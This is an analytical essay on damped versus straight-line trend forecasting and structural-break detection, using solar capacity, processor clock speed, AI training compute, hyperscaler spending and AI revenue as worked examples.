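Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the IEA repeatedly underestimated solar installations. Each new outlook started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and then held that level roughly flat. The 2018 edition projected about 100 GW a year for two decades, but the world installed 698 GW in 2025. Koomey suspected that the model contained arbitrary limits on solar's share of the grid and treated policy as almost the only cause of growth.

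When annual installations are flat, capacity grows by the same amount each year, as it does under Gardner and McKenzie's undamped trend. That amount is a shrinking percentage of the total, so a forecast that counts as undamped in the competitions can be very heavily damped on a logarithmic scale.

The IEA's failure does not vindicate the straight line, though. Applying the 42% growth rate to the 67 GW of 2011, with different amounts of damping, gives the following capacities for 2025:

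| Rule (yearly φ, on the logarithm) | Forecast for 2025 (GW) | Error against about 3,000 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (φ = 1) | 9,100 | 3 times too high |
| φ = 0.965 | 3,000 | about right |
| φ = 0.9 | 760 | 4 times too low |
| φ = 0.8 | 260 | 12 times too low |

The table shows that a little damping would have improved the forecast of solar capacity, though nobody could have known in 2012 that 0.965 was the right value, and φ = 0.9 would have been slightly worse than no damping. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. Their own rough extrapolation, offered without error bands, had solar power reaching 20% of world energy use by 2027, which will not happen. In an IEA scenario that Lopez, Keiner and Breyer describe in pv magazine, 15,500 GW of solar panels supply only 18% of primary energy in 2050.

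Growth in annual solar installations slowed from 93% in 2023 to about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that the industry association SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall to 612 GW in 2026. Even then, total capacity would grow by about a fifth. Those who predicted in 2012 that solar growth would fade were right that it would slow, but it slowed much later than they expected.

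Lopez, Keiner and Breyer also summarise a check of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. The agency's cautious projections were mostly accurate for total energy demand, which grew slowly, but far too low for solar, which grew fast.

### Trends that stopped

Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. According to Way and colleagues, it spread about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have recently, but its output then levelled off. Extending its early growth in a straight line would have given a badly wrong forecast.

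The cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled over the decades, and Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that expert forecasts were about three times too low for much of that time. The forecasters expected nuclear power to get cheaper as other technologies had, even though its measured cost was rising. This is a reason to be wary of assuming that a new technology will improve, but it is weak evidence against extending an improvement that has already lasted for years.

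Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, is a clearer example of a simple trend failing. Intel's desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a rise of nearly 40% a year. Ten more years at that rate would have given about 100 gigahertz, but the fastest mainstream chips in 2014 ran at a little over 4. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank further, so faster chips would have overheated. A damped trend with φ = 0.9 a year would still have given about 26 gigahertz.

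Yet the number of transistors per chip kept growing, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster who had used clock speed to measure computing power in general would have mistaken this change of method for a collapse. *The real cost of sequencing* explains long exponential trends in computing as a chain of S-curves, in which a new technique takes over as an older one levels off. On this account, a trend lasts as long as new techniques keep arriving, and none arrived to keep clock speed rising.

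Breaks can also speed up a trend. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, found that costs began to fall faster around 2010 for a given increase in the total payload launched. Its central forecast uses the growth in payload since then, which is a form of breakpoint-aware extrapolation. Under that forecast, the cost of launching a kilogram would fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040.

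### The technologies that left no record

Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories, for example, has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The backtests include few such technologies. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, which excluded any product that failed after a few years.

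Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies affects the results more directly. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, including the years their forecasts were supposed to predict. This could exclude a technology that improved for a decade and then got worse, along with the forecasts that would have failed most. Forecast errors for technologies in general are probably larger than those reported.

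Predicting which technologies will succeed is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of "breakthrough" technologies to be poor forecasts. The difficulty is less serious for a series that has grown steadily for ten years, because the technology has already passed the stage at which most stall. But forecasters chose the AI series for their rapid growth, so some of that growth may be luck that will not repeat.

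### Why damping looks less useful here

In the technology backtests, a straight line on a logarithmic scale appears roughly unbiased for about a decade, whereas in the competitions straight lines tended to overshoot. The results differ partly because the competitions kept series with no lasting trend, and damping helps most with those. They don't directly contradict each other, because neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond tested a damped trend. An unbiased forecast can still have larger errors than a damped one if its slope is poorly estimated.

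How much damping would bad measurement justify? If the true growth rate is constant, the expected error is smallest when the forecaster keeps this fraction of the measured slope:

growth² / (growth² + K²/m)

This shrinks the slope by a constant proportion, as the Theta method does by halving it, and does not make it fade over time. For a series like those in M4, with growth of 3% a year, noise of 6% and 12 past changes, the fraction of the slope kept is 75%. It is 84% for solar panels and 98% for transistors. The technology series grew more steadily than those in the competitions, with yearly shocks usually about as large as the yearly improvement or smaller. They were no longer than the competition series, and many had only 15 or 20 points. Even if the yearly noise in AI training compute were as large as its yearly growth, 12 years of data would justify keeping 92% of its slope.

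The scale on which a trend is fitted also matters. Most of the competition evidence is about trends that add a fixed amount each period, and a trend of this kind fitted solar capacity badly.

Finally, Wright's law offers one explanation for why some trends last and how they could fade. Solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, as Koomey notes, and lower prices helped to sell more panels. As long as production doubles every three years, costs fall by 7–9% a year. If annual production stopped growing, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, so the yearly fall in cost would shrink. How much to damp the trend would then depend on future production, or in the case of AI on future investment, which forecasters cannot work out from the cost series alone. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with stalled production to test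 this. Way and colleagues cite some evidence that costs keep falling at the old pace even after a technology has saturated its market.

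## Damping as a hedge when growth is driven by investment

The same damped trend can come from expecting growth to fade a little every year or from expecting it to continue at full speed until it suddenly stops at an unknown time. The second expectation may suit AI better, because much of the growth in computing power depends on a few companies spending far more each year, and their lenders and shareholders could refuse to pay for further increases.

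### One belief, two forecasts

Suppose that the logarithm of a series rises by a fixed slope each year. Every year the trend continues with probability φ and otherwise stops for good. The series then grows in the first year with probability φ, in the second with probability φ², because the trend has to survive twice, and so on. The mean of its total log growth over *h* years is

slope × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

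which is exactly the damped-trend formula. Here the damping parameter is the yearly chance that the trend survives.

The median forecast, by contrast, is the straight line as long as the probability that the trend survives all *h* years, φ^h, is more than one half. With a 10% yearly risk of a stop, the median follows the line for six years and then stays flat.

| Years ahead | Chance that the trend is still running | Median (years' worth of growth) | Mean, or damped trend (years' worth of growth) |
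|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 53% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 48% | 6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 6 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 21% | 6 | 7.1 |

Which forecast is better depends on how errors are scored. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. In the earlier five-year example, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and φ at 0.9, the mean absolute error would be 2.9 doublings for the straight line and 3.5 for the damped trend. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, would be 4.9 for the straight line and 3.9 for the damped trend. Damping is a hedge because it gives up some accuracy in the likely case to limit the error if the trend stops early.

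The damped forecast also averages the logarithms of the possible growth multiples, so it is much lower than the average of the multiples themselves. In the example, it is a 255-fold increase, while the average is about 1,125-fold. A chip supplier planning for average demand would need the larger number.

### Breaks that bring a new slope

McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, gave φ a similar meaning, 25 years after they had proposed it as a practical fix. In their model the slope changes each period according to

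new slope = A × old slope + a random shock

where A is 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise. While A stays at 1, the slope only drifts. When A is 0, the old slope disappears and an unrelated one replaces it. They showed that for such a series the standard damped trend gives the smallest mean squared error. A trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, or nine years if φ is 0.9 a year.

A break in this model is not a permanent stop, but the new slope is as likely to be negative as positive, so on average it adds nothing to the forecast. For training compute that assumption is probably too pessimistic, since chips would go on improving even if budgets stopped growing. If growth after a break averages *r* a year on the logarithmic scale, the mean forecast becomes

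r × h + (slope − r) × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

and the forecaster should damp the trend towards *r* instead of towards zero.

McKenzie and Gardner originally saw damping as a correction for the fact that straight lines must eventually fail. By 2010 they believed that most trends run for a while and then change, and that a straight line is a good approximation only over short periods. They argued for this without testing it. The competition results on average error can't show whether they were right either, because a slope that shrinks smoothly leads to the same point forecasts as one that breaks at random. But McKenzie and Gardner noted that sudden breaks require much wider prediction intervals.

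Gardner and McKenzie designed their 1985 method to deal with noise in the measured slope, which is a separate reason to damp. To correct for noise, a forecaster shrinks the slope by the same proportion in every future year, whereas the risk of a break builds up over time. For long AI series the break matters more. Keeping 92% of the slope, to allow for very noisy growth in training compute, lowers the five-year multiple from 1,845 to about 1,000, while a 10% yearly risk of a stop lowers it to 255. Noise becomes a serious problem when a forecaster measures the slope over only a few months.

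### What drives the growth in training compute

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 among the largest models: 1.69-fold a year for the number of chips, 1.41-fold for their speed and 1.53-fold for training time. Total computing power, the product of the first two, therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that computing power per dollar grew about 1.35-fold a year, so spending on hardware must have grown roughly 1.8-fold a year.

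| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.77 | 44% |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.35 | 23% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 33% |

The growth rates of these factors multiply to about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI measured 4.27-fold annual growth among the models for which it knew all the factors, and attributes the gap to missing data.

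A single φ suits these components badly. Computing power per dollar resembles the technology costs in the backtests, which often improved steadily for decades. Training time has a foreseeable limit. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one whose run takes too long, and Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year unless developers bought more chips to compensate. Rising spending would account for about two-thirds of that growth. If spending stopped rising too, compute would grow only 1.35-fold a year, through hardware improvements.

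### Spending and revenue so far

The best long series on AI investment is capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the following figures. The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the last months of the year, and the figures from 2027 onwards are analysts' average forecasts.

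| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |

The research firm CreditSights estimates that AI accounts for about 75% of the 2026 total, according to Silicon Canals.

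Growth in capital spending has so far sped up, and the undamped trend has done better than more cautious forecasts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended growth of 70% a year to get $770 billion for five companies in 2026, when the companies and analysts expected less. For the first quarter, the trend gave $155.1 billion and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks four of the five, whose combined plans for 2026 rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

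The analysts' forecasts for 2028 to 2030 are nearly flat, like the IEA's old projections of solar installations. This may be mainly because the analysts lack company guidance for those years.

AI revenue has grown faster still, from a much lower base. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022. It puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The rise since the start of 2026 corresponds to 7.5-fold growth a year, but it covers only eight months. Revenue nearly doubled in the first three of those months and then took about four months to double again, so noise alone would justify shrinking this slope.

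Damping at the first sign of a slowdown could still have produced a forecast that was far too low. Before the 2026 surge, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have slowed from 10-fold to 7-fold a year. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, the lower rate gives $28 billion by the end of July and the higher rate about $34 billion. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion.

### The case for momentum

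Companies have already committed to much of the next few years' construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and the operator that supplies it has signed an initial ten-year lease at one of the data centres. The chips arrive in about 16 stages over slightly more than a year, and investors expect to have paid about $24 billion for them by the summer of 2027. A fall in enthusiasm in early 2027 would therefore come too late to stop much of this capacity.

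Lenders also accepted considerable risk. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, guarantees most of the chip debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without its guarantee. That debt pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the guaranteed debt.

Competition also pushes companies to keep investing. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Silicon Canals reports. If revenue keeps growing as it did up to August, companies can recoup their spending and buy more compute to build better models, which bring in more revenue.

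These arguments give better reasons to expect spending to stay high than to expect it to keep growing. A five-year lease commits Anthropic to keep paying the same amount, but growth of 70% a year requires new commitments that are 70% larger each year. If companies stopped signing larger ones, construction already under way could sustain growth for a year or so, but growth would then drop quickly. Competition is also a weaker reason to expect continued growth, since companies that invest because their rivals do may cut back together.

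### The case for a sudden stop

Growth of 70% a year would turn the $777 billion of 2026 into about $6.5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US GDP, which makes $6.5 trillion roughly a fifth of today's US economy. Spending can't stay on that path for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The same is true of revenue. You and Bye calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years.

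Training compute at the leading companies could stay on trend for a while after total investment slows, because they can take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled. Once their share can't grow further, quadrupling their compute each year would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Growth in the world's supply has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

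Limits of this kind show that the trend must bend eventually, but not when, and they don't imply a sudden stop. The way companies now finance the growth is a better reason to expect a sudden stop. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

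On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress was becoming more likely to spread through the financial system. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The guarantees behind Anthropic's expansion, for example, make lending safer as long as Anthropic pays, but if it stopped, its own suppliers would bear part of the loss. The Bank was describing a vulnerability, however, and it expects AI companies to need even more financing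 in 2027.

Investment booms often end with a fall in spending. S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle in which companies keep investing despite higher interest rates, go past the point where the next project earns more than it costs to finance, and then cut back. The stock of chips could still grow during such a fall, because even reduced spending adds new and better ones.

A week after the Bank's warning, reports emerged that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Shares in CoreWeave,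 which rents out AI computing capacity, fell 12% on the day of the news.

A sudden stop would look like this at first, but the evidence is weak. Annualised revenue is an informal measure. AI shares had already fallen in October on a report that OpenAI's figure was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Some of its customers may also have moved to competitors, which would leave total AI revenue unchanged.

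Despite the flat months, OpenAI's revenue is not far below its older trend either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) measured growth of 3.2-fold a year up to August 2025, when annualised revenue was $13 billion. Extending that trend to the end of November 2026 gives about $56 billion, compared with the reported $50 billion.

OpenAI could also keep spending for a time if its revenue stalled. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. However, it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

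A forecaster could take two flat months seriously and still keep the straight line as the median. To illustrate with guessed inputs, suppose that growth has a 10% chance of stopping each year, or 1.7% over two months, and that a company whose growth is continuing has a 10% chance of two flat months anyway. Two flat months then raise the probability that growth has really stopped to about 15%. If continuing growth produces such a lull only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 26%.

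### What to publish

If investment is likely to grow strongly and then break, a damped line on its own is misleading. A better forecast gives the straight line as the median for as long as the trend will probably last, along with the yearly risk of a break and the growth expected afterwards. In the five-year compute example, these could be a 10% yearly risk and growth of 1.35-fold a year after a break, assuming only computing power per dollar keeps improving.

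| What happens | Probability | Compute after five years (multiple of start) |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 59% | 1,845 |
| Break in year 4 or 5 | 14% | 170–550 |
| Break in years 1 to 3 | 27% | 4–50 |

The damped forecast based on the same beliefs is about 380, which lies in the least likely of the three ranges. It is still the right answer for someone who must give a single number and is scored on squared log error. A real forecast would also need ordinary error bands around each row.

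The risk of a break can vary from year to year. Existing contracts make a break less likely in the next year or so, but the growing need for outside money makes one more likely later. If the risk is 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% a year after that, the straight line remains the median forecast for four years. To get the mean, the forecaster replaces each power of φ with the chance that the trend continues to that year. This forecast bends less than an ordinary damped trend at first and more later.

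The hardest part is choosing the annual risk of a break. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude starting point. After *n* years without a break, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Rapid growth in training compute began in 2010, which gives a risk of one in 18. If that risk stays constant, the median forecast follows the straight line for 12 years. Rapid growth in hyperscaler spending began only in 2023, and those three years give a constant risk of one in five, so the median forecast leaves the line after three years. The second count seems more relevant to growth that depends on investment, but three years is very little evidence.

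A sudden break also makes an old forecast badly wrong within a year or two, so it helps to define a break in advance, for example as two consecutive quarters in which the hyperscalers spend no more than they did a year earlier. OpenAI's two flat months would not meet that test. Hyperscaler spending in 2023 might well have met it, since it fell by 3% over the year, but it then grew fivefold in three years.

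## Detecting breaks and choosing how much history to fit

A stop in spending is fairly easy to recognise after a few quarters. A change in growth rate is harder to spot, because noise alone can make steady growth appear to speed up or slow down for a year or two. Forecasters who react to every apparent change will extend many false trends, but if they wait for proof, they will keep using an old slope after growth has changed.

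### One line or two

The Chow test, from 1960, is for a forecaster who already has a date in mind, such as the release of a new kind of model. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k))

Here S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, *n* is the number of points, and *k* is the number of parameters per line, which is two (a level and a slope). A large F is evidence of a break.

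Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the theory for several breaks at unknown dates. Bai and Perron (2003) added a fast algorithm that finds the break dates that minimize the model's total squared error, and methods for computing confidence intervals for those dates.

Each extra break improves the fit, so the forecaster also needs a rule for when to stop adding them. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

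BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with the number of parameters, *p*. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. If the lines before and after the break have to meet, a break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 17 points, the bent line then has a lower BIC than the straight line only if it cuts the squared error by at least 28%.

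### Why chance breaks look real

If a series has no break, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the date is fixed beforehand. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so a real search is less prone to error than that, but it still needs a stricter threshold. For a shift in a series' average, searching the middle 70% of the dates raises the 5% threshold from about two standard errors to about three. Picking the date by looking at the chart is also a search, so an ordinary Chow test at that date uses too low a threshold.

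Ho and colleagues tested how often a procedure for detecting accelerations in AI capability scores reports false ones. They simulated models and benchmarks, fitted two lines with an estimated break date, and reported an acceleration when the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio. In simulations with no acceleration, the procedure still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, if one period in five contained a real acceleration and the procedure detected every one, about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend the procedure as a prompt for further investigation.

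AI forecasters also work with fewer data points than their databases contain, because they usually fit the trend only to models that set a record on release, and most models don't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* started with 149 models, of which only 17 set records. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, but moving a break by a day barely changes the fit, so this amounted to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests.

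Those few points also depend on one another. If a model scores too high by luck, it becomes the record and keeps slightly better models out of the series until one beats the inflated score. A single error can therefore affect several months of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checks for this by repeating its analysis with values interpolated for every day.

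### How long a real change takes to show

Suppose that a series doubles every year, so that its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.30 a year. Growth then speeds up to fourfold a year, or 0.60. A new model arrives every three months and typically lands 0.2 above or below the line, a factor of about 1.6. The standard error of the new slope is

noise / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

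One year after the break, there are five points, and the standard error of the slope is about 0.25. The slope has risen by 0.30, which is only 1.2 standard errors. Even a forecaster who knew the break date and the old slope exactly would detect the change only about 22% of the time with a test at the 5% level.

After two years there are nine data points, the standard error is about 0.10, and the change is clear at 2.9 standard errors. The same test would now detect it 83% of the time. But a forecaster who had to search for the date of the change, and so required three standard errors, would still miss it slightly more often than not.

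Waiting helps much more than collecting extra data. Having nine models in the first year instead of five would lower the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.21. Larger changes show up sooner, such as the one around 2010 that more than tripled the slope of the training compute trend.

In their simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months, but their data were much less noisy than the data in the example. Their illustrative settings used about 60 models a year and noise equal to a month or two of progress, whereas the noise in the example equals eight months of progress at the old rate. When they raised the noise eightfold, detection took about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

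Standard tests also miss breaks near the end of a series, where forecasters most need to detect them. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, explain that the tests typically set aside the last 5–15% of the data and assume that it contains no break. The usual thresholds also don't account for repeating the test whenever new data arrive.

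Climate researchers face similar delays. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes a study that calculated that warming would have had to speed up by at least 55% in 2012 for the change to be detectable in 2024, and that a 35% change in 2010 would become detectable only around 2035. The study found no recent surge. Less than two years later, RealClimate (2026) discussed an analysis in which three statistical methods all detected a significant acceleration. Robert Lund, who co-wrote the earlier study, still urged caution, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

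Economists have had the same trouble with US productivity. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes that economists were debating whether information technology had permanently raised growth barely a decade before they began to discuss a slowdown.

### How much old data to keep

After a break, including old data biases the estimated slope, but fitting only the few new points makes it noisy. The table shows this trade-off for the same example, assuming the old and new lines meet at the break. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of the yearly slope, which combines bias and noise.

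| Time since break | Models in the fit | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 since the break | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | those 5 and the 3 before | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1 year | those 5 and the 16 before | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 2 years | 9 since the break | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | those 9 and the 3 before | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2 years | those 9 and the 16 before | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

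One year after the break, including three models from before it reduces the error by about a third, even though they followed a different trend. Two years after the break, including them hardly helps, and including four years of pre-break data doubles the error.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) derives the general result that data from before a break help regression forecasts most when the break is small and recent, and when the series has become noisier since. But a forecaster has to estimate both the date and the size of the break. In the paper's simulations, a formula that used these estimates to balance bias against noise usually did slightly worse than discarding all data from before the estimated break.

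The best method depended on the size of the break. After a large break, it helped to estimate its date and then either use only later data or choose the starting point that would have given the best recent forecasts. After a small one, it was often better to average forecasts from many starting points without estimating a date. When there was no break, the methods that ignored break dates had at most two or three per cent more squared error than using all the data.

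These simulations used 100 to 200 observations, yet when a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the search placed it at 62 on average. A series of 17 AI records is much shorter, which is a reason to average rather than rely on one estimated break date. Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest having at least two or three times as many observations as parameters. For a straight line that means four to six points, or nine to fifteen months of quarterly records.

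### Forecasts that adapt without a test

Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that unmodelled shifts are the main reason economic forecasts fail. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) sets out the argument. A model that leaves out an important variable is less accurate, but its errors still average zero as long as the averages in the economy stay the same. If the average of the variable being forecast shifts, even a model that described the past perfectly will keep missing in the same direction until someone updates it.

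A change in slope on a logarithmic scale is this kind of shift because it changes the average growth rate. A forecast that returns to the old long-run growth rate will therefore keep erring in the same direction. This supports Gardner's objection to pulling recent trends towards long-term ones.

Castle, Clements and Hendry describe several methods that adapt quickly, including exponential smoothing. Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Differencing replaces the long-run average growth rate with the latest observed growth. Pooling averages forecasts from several models. They compare such methods to insurance because the forecaster accepts larger random errors to avoid a long run of misses in the same direction.

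For AI series, guarding against a break in the level adds less error than guarding against a break in the slope. Starting a forecast from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs, adjusts to a jump immediately and adds an error of about 0.2 in the example. But growth over the latest quarter, converted to a yearly rate, would have noise of about 1.1, nearly four times the change in slope that the forecaster wants to detect. Using growth over the latest full year reduces the noise to 0.28.

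Forecast comparisons on real data give modest support for looking for breaks. Eklund and colleagues used many UK and US economic series to test a monitoring method that adds up the errors of successive one-step forecasts. These errors roughly cancel while a relationship is stable, but after a break their sum drifts in one direction and eventually crosses a threshold, which triggers an alarm. The forecaster then gradually shifts weight from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the alarm.

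Monitoring for breaks improved forecasts only slightly, so Eklund and colleagues preferred methods that don't depend on detecting one. None of these methods was best everywhere, but averaging forecasts fitted from different starting points was sometimes the most accurate and lost little accuracy when there was no break. They also cite a comparison by Clark and McCracken in which averaging different models was consistently among the best approaches and fixed rolling windows were among the worst. Eklund and colleagues scored forecasts only one period ahead. The forecast error from a wrong slope grows with the horizon, so missing a break or detecting a false one would matter more in a forecast several years ahead.

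Climate Econometrics' *Card forecasts for M4* (2019) describes Castle, Doornik and Hendry's entry in the M4 competition, which averaged a forecast with damped growth and one from an adaptive model of how each value depends on the one before. The entry beat the damped trend without estimating when any breaks occurred.

Clements shows in *On winning forecasting competitions in economics* that causal models don't necessarily win when averages shift. This qualifies the good results of rule-based forecasting on the M1 series, because an analyst who understands why a series grew can still miss a change.

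Knowing the cause of a break may help more once it has happened. Epoch AI backtested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. An automatic search for a break did worse. But Epoch AI chose that split after seeing how important reasoning models had become, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known. Several accelerating curves also forecast well.

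### A jump, a new slope or a new instrument

A series can jump to a higher level and then grow at its old rate, or it can keep its level and grow faster. The difference is small at first but soon becomes large. If a series has been doubling every year, a one-off doubling leaves it twice as high as the old trend three years later, while a doubled slope on a log scale leaves it eight times as high.

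Over short periods, a jump in level is easy to mistake for a change in slope. If a series grows twofold a year (a slope of 0.30 in log10 units) and also jumps twofold in the middle of a two-year window, a single line fitted to nine quarterly points has a slope of 0.50, which implies 3.2-fold growth a year. A two-line fit can be similarly wrong if the lines have to meet at the break, because it cannot represent a jump. Epoch AI imposed that condition in its search over 5,000 dates. When it later split the data by model type, it allowed both a jump and a new slope, and found both.

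A third possibility is that the measurement changed but the pace of progress did not. Researchers may replace easy tasks with hard ones, or developers may start training models for the kind of question in the benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 accelerations in the ECI and in time horizons could come from a shared measurement artefact. If so, their agreement would not be independent confirmation. The post does not test this explanation.

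Researchers can check whether a change in the measure caused a break by scoring the same models with both the old and new versions. If the new version adds a constant amount to every score, they can add that amount to the older scores and keep the old slope. METR's doubling time stayed the same when it revised its tasks, so its choice of tasks is unlikely to have produced the trend. But this doesn't rule out a flaw common to both sets, such as their concentration on software.

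## Why a saturation curve fitted early is unreliable

Tests for breaks can only detect a change in growth after it has happened. Some forecasters try to predict the next change by fitting a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. A reliable fit would show how much to damp a trend and when. But before its inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling, the curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far away.

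### How small the early difference is

For a quantity *y* that follows a logistic curve with ceiling *K*,

growth rate = k × (1 − y/K)

where *k* is the growth rate at the start, when *y* is tiny. The resulting curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

with its inflection point at date *t₀*. Long before that date, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve coincides with the exponential E = K × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing *y* by *E* gives 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/K. Therefore

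y = E × (1 − y/K)

The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction y/K, where y is the logistic curve's current value and K is its ceiling. At a time horizon of 5 hours, the shortfall is 10% if the ceiling is 50 hours and 1% if it is 500 hours.

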